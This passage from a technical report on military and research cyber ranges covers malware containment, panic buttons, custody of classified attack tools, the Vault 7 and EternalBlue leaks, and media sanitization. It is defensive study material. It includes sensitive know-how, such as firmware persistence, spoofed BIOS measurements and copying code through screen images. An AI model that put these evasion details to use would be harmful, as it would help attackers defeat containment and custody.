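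A guard is still a program that reads hostile messages, so it can have flaws. Using a separate guard for each enclosure limits the damage, because malware that breaks through one can attack the Range Controller but hasn't gained control of the channel to another test.

A guard also can't stop a request that is properly written but harmful. If malware asked for a permitted task but named a machine that belonged to someone else, Rosenstein and Corvese expected the Transaction System to fail to build the list of steps. Malware might also send so many valid requests that the system couldn't process anyone else's. The Action Processor could then give priority to enclosures that sent fewer requests, and the Range Controller could refuse requests above a certain number.

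### The weakness its designers admitted

These defenses protect the range against a compromised test or a faulty component much better than against its own staff. Rosenstein and Corvese restricted physical and electronic access to the Switch Controller, but they conceded that staff with enough access could still leak data and alter the logs.

Dividing the software into parts doesn't solve this if the same person can change all of them. An administrator might connect two tests for ten minutes, copy a file, restore the wiring and delete the log entries. A second copy of the log, on a machine the administrator couldn't reach, would at least preserve the evidence. Requiring two people for any change to the Switch Controller would help more, unless they were working together.

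Similarly, the templates protect the range only against changes that someone requests through the normal system. Adding a template for a new kind of task means changing the control software, which is the situation in which DETER lost isolation. A fixed set of templates should make such changes rarer, but each change could affect every later test that uses it.

The Johns Hopkins system was a prototype, and Rosenstein and Corvese's slides on it include no results from an attack on it. The Orlando range came from a separate Lockheed Martin prototype, so its design may differ. Christensen described tools at Orlando that "automatically wire" equipment into the arrangement a test needs, but did not describe the switches or checks behind them. Lockheed Martin (2023) later announced that the Army had also selected it to plan, run and support events at the Charleston site.

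### Moving a server from a Secret test to an unclassified one

Suppose a Secret test has finished with one of its servers, and an unclassified test needs it. In the Johns Hopkins system, a machine could be available, assigned or resetting. The steps below illustrate how the system could use those states to move the server safely, although the real templates may have differed in detail.

1. A staff member asks the system to release the server from the Secret test. The Range Controller finds that this would change the wiring, so it passes the request to the Switch Controller.
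2. The Transaction System finds the template for releasing a machine and fills in the names of the server and the test. If the server doesn't belong to that test, it rejects the request.
3. The Action Processor switches off the server, removes all its connections to the Secret test, checks that none remain, and records the server as resetting.
4. It connects the server to the wiping system and to nothing else. Once the wipe is complete, it removes that connection and records the server as available.
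5. The staff member makes a new request, to add the server to the unclassified test. The Transaction System builds a new list of steps, beginning with a check that the server is available and has no connections.
6. The Action Processor connects the server to the unclassified test, checks that it can reach only machines in that test, and switches it on.

The system has to disconnect the server from the Secret test before wiping it, because malware in that test could otherwise infect the server again. It also has to finish the wipe before connecting the server to the unclassified test, where a program could copy any Secret files still on the disk.

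A power failure between steps 3 and 4 would leave the server disconnected but not wiped. The record would still show it as resetting, so no template would add it to a test when the power came back. A switch that reported a disconnection it hadn't made would be more dangerous. The check in step 3 would catch this only if it tested the connection itself, for example by trying to send a signal across it. None of the checks would reveal Secret data that the wipe had missed, because the server would be correctly wired and recorded.

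On DETER, the same move would mean changing the VLAN number for each of the server's connections and updating the Tagger's table. This is quicker and needs no equipment to move physical connections. But the server would stay attached to the same switch as both tests, and one wrong VLAN number could leave it connected to the first test after it joined the second.

### Running events at different classification levels

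MILS saves a range a great deal of time by letting it run events at different classification levels side by side. Without it, the range would have to finish its Secret work and wipe everything before admitting an unclassified customer, or buy a complete set of equipment for each level.

Under Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS), each event has its own environment at a single classification level, so the software inside a Secret test doesn't have to distinguish Secret files from Top Secret ones. If everyone instead shared one system that labeled each file by classification and decided who may open it, every part of that system would have to handle the labels correctly. Separate environments also protect events at the same level from each other. Two companies with competing products may both be running Secret tests, and neither should see the other's results.

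The events still share a building, a pool of equipment and the system that assigns the equipment. That system has to be trustworthy enough for the most sensitive event on the range, even while it is setting up an unclassified one. Customers' own precautions can't protect their tests if that system fails.

According to Christensen, the National Cyber Range could run four events at once in 2015, and the events could be at different classification levels. A year later, Tamburello described the same capability as four independent test beds. The Orlando building could host at least two independent events on site, in suites that each had two test rooms and a conference room. Other customers could use the range remotely.

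The capacity of four is the operators' own figure. Christensen said that others had independently validated the range's capabilities, but he did not say who they were or whether they had tried to cross from one event to another. There was also little public experience with such designs. When Rosenstein and Corvese presented theirs at a workshop in 2012, they asked whether anyone in the audience had designed a range for simultaneous experiments at different security levels, and how they had kept the experiments physically separate.

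### Networks that join ranges

Many customers of a military range work elsewhere, and some tests need equipment that exists at only one site. The National Cyber Range connects to other sites through two networks. One is the Joint Information Operations Range (JIOR), which links many sites. The other belongs to the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC), a Pentagon program that connects test facilities across the country. Christensen said that an event could run entirely at the National Cyber Range or include other sites on either network.

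*Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC) 101* (Hudgins and Norman, 2023) describes two networks. The JMETC Secret Network is always connected, and the Navy has used it six days a week since 2012 to test its Triton surveillance drone. The JMETC MILS Network has links for specific events, so staff can connect only the sites that an event needs.

A link that exists only during an event gives live malware less time to find a way across and fewer sites to reach than a permanent link does. It also leaves no connection afterwards for anything that remains on the equipment. A permanent link is more convenient, and its standing security agreements save customers time when they set up an event. But conditions at a site can change after people sign an agreement, for example if a technician adds a connection for another project.

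Each site that joins an event adds its own switches, staff and outside connections. If, for illustration, each site independently has a 1 percent chance of an unnoticed link to another network, the chance that at least one site has such a link is about 5 percent with five sites and about 18 percent with 20. A large exercise therefore needs a much higher standard at each site to be as safe as a small one.

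The location of every participant matters for containment, because a worm that crosses the link has to be stopped by whatever defenses exist at the other end. Tamburello concluded from the range's large exercises, which connected hundreds of subnetworks and thousands of machines, that connectivity "makes range location irrelevant". That may be true for a customer who wants access to a realistic network, but it doesn't apply to containment.

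Encryption does little to stop malware from spreading between connected sites. DETER linked its two sites, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, through encrypted tunnels. These tunnels stop people along the route from reading or altering the traffic, but they carry a worm as reliably as legitimate data.

DETER could manage its two sites as a single testbed with the same rules. Benzel and colleagues warned that joining testbeds under different managers is much more complicated. The sites may have different policies and levels of containment, and their managers may not know how far to trust one another's users. One site might let its users browse the web from machines that the other assumes are isolated. Malware could then escape through those machines even though both sites followed their own rules.

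DETER once made an exception for an experimenter whose special hardware was at another site. The operators trusted the experimenter and connected the hardware through an encrypted tunnel, placed so that a security breach at the far end would affect only that experiment. Benzel and colleagues added that this depended on DETER's other defenses working properly. Connecting a remote site to only one test is a sensible precaution on any range. It protects the other tests, but it doesn't protect the remote site from the malware in its own test.

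Engineers have also found it hard to join military ranges. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics specialists, described a project to combine an Air Force range with the National Cyber Range. The participants wanted to integrate the two rather than just connect them. Captain Andrew Dunn, the chief engineer on the Air Force side, called the level of integration unprecedented and said it had been "eye opening". Closer integration makes an exercise more realistic, but it also means more programs at each site accept messages from the other. Engineers need to treat the messages to every one of those programs with the same suspicion that the Johns Hopkins designers applied to messages from their own test enclosures.

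## Bringing in, running and stopping live malware and classified attack tools

A range has to be isolated before malware starts running on it and stay isolated until someone has stopped the malware, so staff need rules about the order of their work. Military ranges haven't published their rules. The fullest public sequence is in the 2007 plan for DETER, where Ostrenga and colleagues divided a malware experiment into phases and set conditions for moving from one to the next.

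Their plan allows for malware trying to escape and experimenters making mistakes, but not for experimenters deliberately helping the malware. They accepted that a disloyal member of staff could defeat any security. Assuming that staff are loyal is reasonable for an old worm that thousands of analysts already have, but it is a poor assumption for a classified attack tool that somebody may want to steal.

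### Approving, delivering and checking the sample

An executive committee assessed the risks of every application to use DETER before approving it. Malware experiments got closer scrutiny, and staff had to make sure that newcomers knew how to handle samples safely. Reviewing applications before any malware arrives means that a refused project leaves no samples to secure or destroy.

In Montreal, the university committee that reviewed the work of Calvet and colleagues also vetted their precautions. The administration also had to approve the laboratory's security rules, partly to check that they didn't infringe on anyone's privacy or right of access to education. Such a committee can judge whether an experiment is worth its risk, but it has only the applicant's description and can't check that the file on the disk is the worm named in the application.

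In the DETER plan, the experimenter next sends the sample on a CD, a DVD or an external hard drive, clearly marked and ideally with a description of the malware. The label helps prevent a colleague who finds the disk from putting it into an office computer. Ostrenga and colleagues ruled out delivery over the internet at first, even for encrypted files, because antivirus researchers avoided it to prevent accidental releases. Emailing a file can leave copies on mail servers, in download folders and in backups, whereas staff can lock a single disk in a cabinet. Some antivirus researchers had already begun to send password-protected archives over the internet, and Ostrenga and colleagues thought DETER might do the same once its staff had more experience.

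Staff then decrypt the sample on an isolated computer and run an antivirus scanner on it, with automatic deletion turned off to keep the sample intact. If the scanner misses the sample, staff do not move it to the next stage, because later scans would probably miss it too. If the sample behaves unexpectedly at this point, it affects only one computer, which staff can wipe.

If the sample passes, staff load the encrypted copy into the Malware Archive server, a machine set aside for the project. The control software assigns this server only to experiments that have the special firewall, so an experimenter who forgets to request the firewall gets no malware.

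### Rehearsing, closing the firewall and releasing the key

DETER ran on a version of Emulab, testbed software from the University of Utah. Emulab normally has a control server, which assigns and loads the test machines, and a file server, which stores users' files. For a malware experiment, DETER would build a second copy of both servers inside the experiment, a setup called Emulab-in-Emulab. The inner servers do the routine work, so the test machines don't need to contact the real ones. If malware takes over the inner control server, it gains control of machines that are already inside the experiment and that staff will wipe at the end.

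The experimenter builds this arrangement and tests it without malware. During the rehearsal, a wrong address or a missing program causes only a failed connection, which the experimenter can fix with ordinary tools. After the firewall closes, the experimenter can't download missing programs and has to use a separate web browser to send requests to the real control system, because the experiment's own control panel can no longer reach it.

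When the rehearsal works, the experimenter asks the control system to establish containment. The firewall then blocks everything except the inspected screen-and-keyboard connection. The control system releases the malware only after it has verified this containment.

The decryption key stays in the real control system's database, outside the experiment, until the firewall is closed. The control system then copies the key to the inner file server, and the experimenter uses it to unpack the malware. In an alternative version, the malware is on a switched-off external drive that only the real control server can turn on. In both versions, the malware is inside the experiment from the start, but nobody can run it until the firewall is closed.

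Keeping the key in the control database lets the software ensure that the firewall is closed before anyone unpacks the malware. If staff instead gave the experimenter the key along with the disk, safety would depend on the experimenter remembering to close the firewall first. Someone behind schedule might unpack the malware during the rehearsal to save an hour. Even with the key in the database, someone could still unpack the malware while the firewall is open if the control system wrongly records it as closed.

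Ostrenga and colleagues hadn't decided between the key and the drive, and planned to use one or both while they learned about the costs and risks. The drive has one clear advantage because staff can switch it off again, whereas they can't take back a key that an experimenter has already seen.

During the run, the experimenter types a command over the screen-and-keyboard connection, and a program inside the firewall unpacks the malware and puts it in place. The experimenter can watch what the malware does without receiving any of its files, because the connection sends back only images of the screen, which can't run as code.

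This connection is much better at preventing accidents than theft. A one-megabyte program displayed in hexadecimal is about two million characters, or 500 screens at 4,000 characters each. Someone with screen-recording software could capture those screens in a few minutes and then turn them back into a working program.

While the malware runs, antivirus scanners check the control servers and the firewall, and an intrusion detection system watches the control network. Benzel and colleagues later proposed checking continuously and automatically that an experiment stayed within its agreed limits. Responses to a violation could range from emailing the user and operators to ending the experiment.

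### The panic button

If malware seems to be leaking out, someone has to be able to cut off the experiment at once. Ostrenga and colleagues planned to use Emulab's panic button, which disconnects a malware experiment from the rest of the testbed. The button is on a web page outside the experiment, so the user can press it even if malware has taken over every test machine.

Stoller (2004, *The panic button*) added code for a panic button to Emulab. When an authorized user presses the button and confirms, a script locks the experiment so that nobody can alter or end it in the normal way. The script then disables the switch port that connects the experiment's firewall to the control network, and emails the operators.

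The button leaves the test machines running and connected to each other, so a worm can keep spreading among them. In the DETER plan, pressing it would also cut the experimenter's screen connection, which passes through the same firewall. Nobody outside could then see what the malware was doing, but the contents of the machines' memory would remain for investigators.

Only an administrator can end the experiment after that. Stoller's code switches off the test machines, sets them to start from a small system in memory instead of their disks, and switches them on again. If any step fails, the code stops and leaves the firewall in place. But if they all succeed, it removes the firewall before confirming that every machine has started from the clean system. A machine that started from its infected disk instead could be back on the shared network.

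The first half of the script has a similar weakness because it records the experiment as "paniced" before it sends the switch the command to disable the port. If the switch doesn't respond, the record will show an emergency stop while the connection is still live. Stoller acknowledged in a comment that a failure here would leave things inconsistent. The script sends a warning about the failure, but addresses it to the person who pressed the button. The button also works through the control system, so staff should know which cable to unplug if malware has disabled that system.

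In a later version, Stoller extended the button to all experiments and gave it two levels. The default level restarts every machine into the clean system, and the second disables the control network. Restarting stops malware that is running from the disk or in memory, but it erases the memory that might show how the malware got out. Disabling the network preserves this evidence but lets the malware keep running.

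That version also limited the button to administrators, and Stoller asked whether this was right. The experimenter is often the first to notice that something is wrong. If a worm tries 100 addresses a second, it will try another 60,000 during a ten-minute search for an administrator. An experimenter who presses the button by mistake loses a day's work, which is minor by comparison.

The University of Utah's *Powder PanicButton* proposes a third approach, which is to switch off the power at Powder, a wireless testbed in Utah. The engineers wanted everything to stop completely, and some devices might not reset. Disabling a network port would not stop a radio from transmitting. The engineers also proposed a web page that would take the person on duty straight to the panic button and tell them to press it.

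### What DETER built

Ostrenga and colleagues described only a plan, with the programming and the friendly attack still to come, but some of its parts did exist. Emulab had the panic button, and undated DETERLab staff notes show that people there used Emulab-in-Emulab, although they had never tried some of its functions.

Other notes from DETERLab describe much looser handling of samples. The staff had a 60-gigabyte malware archive and expected to receive about another gigabyte a day over SSH, whereas the plan had called for marked disks. They intended to keep the archive on a password-protected shared drive. Users were not to copy malware out of an experiment or run it in an ordinary one. The notes list policy as needing more work and leave open how an experimenter would mark an experiment in the testbed as needing special treatment.

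The service DETERLab eventually offered kept the requirement for staff approval, and its software rejected any risky experiment that lacked it. The web form accepted "Unknown" as a malware type. The instructions don't mention a scanner check on arrival or a delayed key. DETERLab told users that if an experiment needed no outside connection, it might take no containment measures beyond those it applied to every experiment.

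In 2014 Alwabel and colleagues, who worked at the institute that ran DETER, still called live malware research "an elite undertaking" that a few expert groups carried out in their own closed environments. The full 2007 procedure had evidently not become a routine service. The order of its steps is well reasoned, but there is no public evidence of how well it would have worked against real malware.

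### Who is responsible on an Air Force range

Military ranges rely on a chain of command instead of a committee like DETER's. The Department of the Air Force's *Cyberspace Range Planning and Operations* (2022), a manual binding on the Air Force and Space Force, divides the work as follows.

| Person or office | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Range commander | Answers for the range's compliance with the manual, decides its daily priorities, manages agreements on connections to other networks, and appoints the operations and safety officers |
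| Operations officer | Supervises all range activities, writes the range's procedures, checks test plans for security problems, and gets the test architecture approved |
| Safety officer | Assists with independent risk assessments |
| Major command (the higher headquarters to which the range belongs) | Approves the test architecture before the operations officer authorizes an event on a primary range |
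| Authorizing official | Decides whether to accept the risk of the range's continued operation |

The commander can delegate the daily running of the range, but only in writing. The operations officer must be a military officer or a civilian employee of the Defense Department, not a contractor. The operations officer and the safety officer identify threats and their likely impact, which gives the authorizing official a basis for deciding on risk.

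The test architecture is the plan of the systems in an event and how they connect. Approving it beforehand makes sense because a reviewer can remove a dangerous link from a diagram in a minute, while technicians might take days to find the same link among thousands of cables. Review by a higher headquarters also brings in people who aren't under pressure from a waiting customer. But the architecture doesn't fully describe the danger, because two events can have identical diagrams even if one runs a harmless imitation of malware and the other runs a worm that nobody has analyzed.

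The safety officer's independence is less secure. The commander who appoints this officer is also responsible for satisfying customers and running events on schedule, so a safety officer who wants to delay an important exercise may have to argue with the person who appointed them. The major command can also waive the requirement for a safety officer, whereas a waiver for the operations officer needs approval from a higher level.

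The manual describes responsibilities in much more detail than how to handle malware. The Department of the Air Force requires its main range operators to maintain "controlled environments on which malicious code can be deployed", but sets out no procedure for loading the code, starting it or stopping it in an emergency. Each range must write a local supplement on topics such as opening hours, network diagrams and scheduling, but the required contents don't include an emergency stop procedure. Individual ranges may well have one in unpublished documents.

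Connections to the public internet get a separate review. The manual lists the commercial internet among the connections that ranges use, but a range that wants a commercial provider must first request a waiver, which several Defense Department bodies review. The waiver concerns the range's connection as a whole, so someone on the range still has to decide whether a particular event may use it, as DETERLab's staff did for each experiment.

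### Handling attack tools as secrets

The steps for malware also suit a classified attack tool up to a point. Staff should still rehearse without the tool, close the firewall before they release it, and be able to cut off the test. But besides protecting other networks, they have to protect the tool from theft. Someone can steal a copy even if the tool never breaks out of the range, and stopping the test won't recover that copy.

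Disclosure can ruin an attack tool even if nobody steals the code. An adversary who learns which flaw it exploits can fix the flaw and look for signs of earlier attacks. A customer might therefore want to hide the tool's name, its target and the date of the test, none of which needs much protection when a university runs an old worm.

Restricted access means people see only what they need for their work. A network technician may need to know how many machines to connect, but not what the attack tool does to them. The customer's own operators can bring in the tool and run it. The range's staff rarely need its source code, so the customer can supply only the compiled program, which is harder to study or adapt.

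Custody means that someone is responsible for every copy and can show where it has been. A basic custody record includes who brought in the tool, where it is stored, who has opened it and when staff destroyed each copy. DETER requires malware media to be secured when not in use, which covers the disk the malware arrives on but not the copies that a test creates.

Calvet and colleagues protected their most sensitive material with measures that a classified range could also use. They arranged the laboratory in concentric zones, with stricter entry checks closer to the center. Users received training and signed a security policy, and some of those with access to the most sensitive areas agreed to background checks. Only people the laboratory considered low-risk could run the most dangerous experiments.

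An attack tool also needs a legal review. In the Air Force, the assistant secretary for acquisition must ensure that lawyers review any cyber capability that will serve as a weapon "prior to fielding and use", and that the Pentagon reports it to Congress. The lawyers examine, among other things, whether the weapon can be aimed at a military target without indiscriminate harm to civilians. They may need test results to decide, such as whether a tool meant to disable one radar also spreads to the power company's computers. The manual requires the review before fielding and use, so a range may receive a tool that lawyers have not yet cleared. Scheduling a tool for testing does not authorize anyone to use it outside the range.

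### Copies in memory images, traffic captures and logs

A memory image is a file containing everything in a computer's working memory at one moment. Analysts make one to find out what a program was doing. An attack tool can arrive encrypted and never write itself to the disk, but it must decrypt its instructions to run them, so a memory image can contain the working code. It may also contain encryption keys and the addresses of the tool's control servers. Staff can create one by accident, because pausing a virtual machine usually saves its memory to a file on the host server.

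A traffic capture, or a recording of network traffic, can also contain the attack itself. The tool may encrypt everything it sends after breaking in, but the key could be in a memory image from the same test. One employee might release the capture and another the image, each believing their own file was safe.

Spies may already have copied a tool in this way. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group it calls Buckeye had used versions of US National Security Agency (NSA) tools at least a year before they leaked. Symantec had no proof of how the group got them, but suggested as one possibility that the group had rebuilt them from network traffic captured during an American attack.

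Logs usually contain less, but they can still reveal the tool. An intrusion detection system may store the packet that set off an alarm. A crash report can include part of the failed program's memory, and antivirus software may keep a copy of the tool in its quarantine folder. A list of the operator's commands shows how to use the tool, and that knowledge may be as sensitive as the code.

DETER's plan to scan results before release doesn't help with a new attack tool, because scanners don't recognize it. The safest course is to treat every recording as if it were the tool until a qualified person has examined it. Before the event starts, staff should also list every program that will record data, so that they know about every copy they need to protect.

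### The CIA's loss of its hacking tools

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) is the most detailed public account of failed custody. On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had tools from the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence, in a collection it called Vault 7. The agency's internal investigators called the leak the largest data loss in CIA history. SiliconANGLE reported that Senator Ron Wyden made parts of their report public in a letter to the Director of National Intelligence, and The Washington Times covered the release on 16 June 2020.

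The investigators concluded that a CIA employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. The range is so wide because the network the data came from did not monitor what its users did. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The investigators added that if the thief had given the data to a hostile state and nobody had published it, the agency might still not know.

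The tools were on DevLAN, the network where the center developed its software. The investigators called its daily security practices "woefully lax" and found several specific failures:

- Most of the sensitive cyber weapons were not in separate compartments, so a user could reach tools that had nothing to do with his or her own work.
- Users shared administrator passwords. A log that records only a shared account can't show which person copied a file.
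- The network had no effective controls on removable media such as USB drives.
- Users had access to old data indefinitely, so a single theft could include years of work.

DevLAN was certified and accredited, and it met all the agency's requirements at the time. No single officer had the power to make sure that all the agency's systems were secure from construction to retirement, so nobody was accountable when DevLAN wasn't. The agency had also concentrated its security reviews and training on administrators of its main network, rather than on the developers of attack tools, who had extraordinary access on a separate network.

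The investigators judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold folder", which held the final versions of all the tools and their source code. The folder was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to copy. WikiLeaks had also published older material, although the folder contained newer versions that were easier to use. This indirect evidence suggests that an extra barrier inside the network limited the damage even though the thief was an employee.

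The CIA investigators recommended stricter rules for attack tools and zero-day exploits. They wanted the agency to separate knowledge, tools and people, physically and on its networks, and to enforce strict need-to-know access. In July 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the leak. In February 2024, nearly seven years after the material became public, a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for that and other crimes.

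DevLAN was a development network, not a range, and large parts of the report remain secret. But a range that receives attack tools must also control passwords, removable media and old copies, and it has visitors who change from event to event. The report is unusually credible on these points because the agency was describing its own failures to its own leaders.

### The NSA tools and WannaCry

The theft of the NSA's tools caused much more visible harm. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in Windows file sharing to run code on another computer without anyone opening a file or clicking a link.

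The next month, attackers combined EternalBlue with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. The NSA had built EternalBlue to break into selected computers, but the attackers' worm, WannaCry, spread to any vulnerable machine it could find. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. British hospitals had to cancel appointments and turn away ambulances. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

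The NSA hasn't published an account of the loss comparable to the CIA's, and the public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers obtained the tools. The case shows how much damage a stolen tool can do, but not which custody measure would have prevented the theft.

It also shows the value of preparing for a loss. Microsoft, reportedly warned by the NSA, released a fix for the flaw in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. The fix protected computers from that attack, but many owners had not installed it by May. CIA investigators found that the agency had neglected to prepare "mitigation packages" in case its own tools were exposed. A range is a good place to prepare such a package, because staff can run the tool against computers with and without a proposed fix before the tool leaks.

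## Clearing the range between events and releasing results

When an event ends, staff have to remove any code that could still run on the equipment and any secrets that the next customer shouldn't see. Aviation Week's *Whatever Happened to Darpa's Cyber Range?* opens with a military range in Texas where contamination several times ruined an expensive test because somebody had forgotten to clean the equipment.

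Removing malware and removing secrets are separate tasks, although overwriting a disk does some of both. Leftover secrets matter when equipment goes to an event with a lower classification or to another customer, but leftover malware matters wherever the equipment goes. For example, a server that moves from an unclassified test to a Secret one has no secrets to leak but can still carry malware.

### Deleted files and restored snapshots

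When someone deletes a file, the operating system usually removes only the entry that records where the file is. The contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them, and ordinary recovery software can often find them. An administrator also can't rely on the list of files that an infected machine displays, because malware can alter it.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine at one moment. Restoring it returns the virtual disk, and sometimes the memory, to that moment. This removes the malware if staff made the snapshot before the malware arrived and the malware never left the virtual machine. Restoring does not change the hypervisor, the server's firmware, or any folder the virtual machine shared with others. For example, if a worm copies itself to a shared folder at two o'clock and staff then restore all 40 virtual machines to their noon snapshots, the outbreak starts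 again when a user opens the infected file. The server's physical drive may also still hold secrets from the discarded versions of the virtual machines.

### Where code and data can remain

| Place | Remedy | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Disks | Start the machine from a trusted system, then overwrite the whole drive or use its built-in sanitize command | Check the tool's report for errors, then read the drive from another machine |
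| Memory | Cut the power at the socket | Confirm at the power unit that the machine draws no current |
| Firmware | Write a trusted copy directly to the chip, or replace the part | Read the chip with an external device and compare it with a copy made before the event |
| Network equipment | Reset it, reload its software and settings from trusted copies, and remove any memory cards | Compare the software and settings with the originals |
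| Shared storage | Give each event its own encrypted area and erase the key afterwards | Account for every copy of the key |
| Control node (the machine that runs one test from inside) | Discard it with the test and build a new one | Compare the new one with the trusted image before connecting it |
| Saved images | Discard images made during the event and load machines only from read-only originals | Compare each image's cryptographic hash, a short number that changes if the file does, with one recorded earlier |

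Memory is the easiest of these to clear because it loses its contents without power. A restart from the keyboard may not interrupt the power, though. Many servers also have a small management computer on the main board that keeps running while the server is off, so staff have to cut the power at the socket.

Firmware is the hardest part to clear. NIST describes the BIOS as having a "unique and privileged position" in a computer, because it runs before anything on the disk. A wiping program therefore starts only after the firmware has run. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, describes LoJax in its *Incident Response Playbook 2020* (2020). Attackers have used this malware outside the laboratory. It installs itself in the firmware and can infect a new operating system as soon as the machine starts. Drives and network adapters have their own firmware, which also survives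 reinstalling the operating system.

Antivirus software is a poor remedy for infected firmware. In Dark Reading's *Safer Boots*, Marco Giuliani of the security company Webroot discussed Mebromi, an earlier BIOS infection. He warned that a tool for cleaning the BIOS must be free of errors, because a mistake could leave the computer unable to start. Range staff have an advantage over home users because they can keep a trusted copy of every chip's contents and restore all of it, without having to find the infected part.

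Staff also cannot rely on a machine's own report that its firmware is clean. *BIOS Chronomancy*, a paper from the research organization MITRE, examined a Dell laptop whose firmware measures the BIOS and sends the result to a security chip. A 51-byte change to the measuring code made it send a recorded measurement of the original BIOS instead of the true one. The researchers considered the attack broadly applicable because every machine they had seen kept its measuring code in rewritable firmware. Staff can avoid this problem by reading the firmware with an external device attached to the chip that stores it, but doing this on hundreds of servers is slow.

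Staff also have to know which chips to read. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), NIST's guide to clearing storage, suggests asking vendors for a statement of volatility, which lists the parts of a product that can retain data. It warns that vendors don't all describe these parts in the same way.

Switches and routers are harder to clear than other computers because staff have fewer ways to access them. The University of Tennessee Health Science Center warns in its disposal procedure that most of them offer only a basic reset, which may not stop a determined person from recovering the data. It also requires staff to remove any storage cards and treat them separately.

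On shared storage, staff usually can't wipe the whole device without destroying other customers' files. Wiping only one customer's part is less reliable, Chandramouli and Hibbard explain, because data may have spilled into other areas, such as the blocks that a drive substitutes for failing ones. If each customer's part has its own encryption key, staff can erase that key and leave the others alone. DETER's plan avoided the problem by giving each malware experiment its own file server, which staff would wipe at the end.

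A saved disk image can reinfect a machine that staff have fully cleaned. Researchers like to save a half-finished experiment and continue it later, but the image includes any changes the malware made or files an AI agent left behind. DETER's plan therefore didn't allow researchers to save the machines from a malware experiment. Each run had to start from the original operating system images, and researchers could carry over only selected files, on an external drive.

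### Discarding the control node

In the Johns Hopkins prototype, Rosenstein and Corvese destroyed each test's control node along with its enclosure. This is sensible because a used control node is unusually hard to check. It exchanges messages with every machine in its test and accumulates scripts, passwords, logs and temporary files that differ from one event to the next, so a technician looking for something out of place would have little to compare it with. A new node should match its original image exactly. If staff had instead reused one control node across tests, malware that infected it in one test could have reached all the machines it managed in the next.

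"Destroying" here probably didn't mean scrapping hardware, since Rosenstein and Corvese defined an enclosure as a logical grouping of equipment that the system could create and dissolve. The physical server running the control node would still need the same cleaning as the others. The design used a separate controller for sanitization, so neither the test's own node nor anything that had taken it over controlled the wiping.

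### NIST's methods for clearing storage

The current edition of the NIST guide is the second revision, which Chandramouli and Hibbard completed in September 2025 to replace one from 2014. According to NIST's announcement of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), it leaves nearly all the technical detail to IEEE 2883 (an industry standard), to NSA specifications, or to another standard that the organization has approved. The draft that Chandramouli and Hibbard published for comment in July 2025 describes three methods:

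- **Clear** replaces the data everywhere that a user can normally write, usually by overwriting. It protects against someone who reads the drive through its ordinary connection.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, but leaves the drive potentially usable.
- **Destroy** makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the drive unusable.

Overwriting works less well on solid-state drives than on the magnetic disks it was designed for. A solid-state drive has spare cells and moves data among its cells to spread the wear, so the user can't write to all of them directly. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of cells that offers the user only 900 GB. Overwriting all 900 GB could leave old data in the other 124 GB. They also advise against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, which sometimes took 39 passes and gained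 very little.

Many drives have a built-in sanitize command that also covers the spare cells, but staff must trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly. Strong magnets can purge older magnetic disks but do not reliably clear flash memory.

Cryptographic erasure is the fastest way to purge a drive. The drive encrypts everything it stores, and staff erase the key, which leaves only scrambled data. Chandramouli and Hibbard rule it out if anyone stored sensitive data on the drive before turning on encryption, or if nobody knows whether that happened. Staff must also erase every copy of the key, including backups. Erasing the key makes malware stored as an ordinary file useless too, but it doesn't affect malware in the drive's firmware, which overwriting wouldn't remove either.

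The guide is meant to keep data confidential, so a drive can meet it while the machine's BIOS is still infected. It also doesn't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve it, so a classified range has to follow whatever standard its authorities accept.

### Keeping equipment at its level or destroying it

The guide's methods suggest a cautious rule for equipment that has handled classified data. Staff should move it to an event at a lower classification level only if they know every part that stores data, have an approved way to purge each one, and can check the result. If they can't do this for a router, for example, they can keep using it for events at its original level, as long as the next customer is allowed to see the previous customer's data.

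If the equipment has failed or can't be useful at its original level, the remaining choice is to destroy it. A broken drive may not respond to overwrite commands but still hold readable data. Chandramouli and Hibbard list burning, melting and disintegration among the ways to destroy a drive. They advise against shredding or crushing for anything but the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment of a modern drive can hold a lot of data. Shooting a hole through a drive, which some emergency procedures call for, can leave parts of it readable in a laboratory.

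Range operators face a similar decision when they suspect firmware malware, even if the data isn't secret. If nobody can read and restore the firmware on a network card, replacing the card may cost less than one spoiled test.

### How long a wipe takes

Overwriting a 4 TB drive at 500 MB per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Reading the whole drive back at the same speed to check it takes another 2.2 hours. Cryptographic erasure typically takes a fraction of a second for a drive of any size, but staff still have to confirm that the command succeeded and that no copy of the key survives.

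If the drive is solid-state and has the same proportion of hidden space as in Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, the 2.2-hour overwrite also misses about 550 GB that the user can't address. Staff could use both methods, erasing the key as soon as the event ends, while the drive is still in the test room, and overwriting the drive later. This protects the data during the move and gives some protection if one of the methods fails.

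The alternative to wiping is to give each program its own hardware. For example, four programs that each need 50 servers for one week in every four could take turns using the same 50. The servers can all overwrite and check their own drives at the same time, so each changeover takes about 4.4 hours. The four changeovers take less than 18 hours in total, which is under 3 percent of the four weeks. With dedicated hardware, the range has to buy 200 servers, and each one is idle for three weeks out of four.

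Wiping is therefore much cheaper, and the time it takes is a weak argument for dedicated hardware. A stronger one is that the wipe may not have worked. If malware survives in a chip on a dedicated server, it stays with the program that brought it in. It can still distort that program's next test, so dedicated servers need cleaning too, but a failed wipe doesn't expose another customer.

A cheaper compromise would be to share the servers and buy each program its own set of drives, which staff lock in a safe between events. This would keep anything left on the drives from reaching another program, but not anything left in the firmware on the server's main board or network card.

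### The National Cyber Range's cycle

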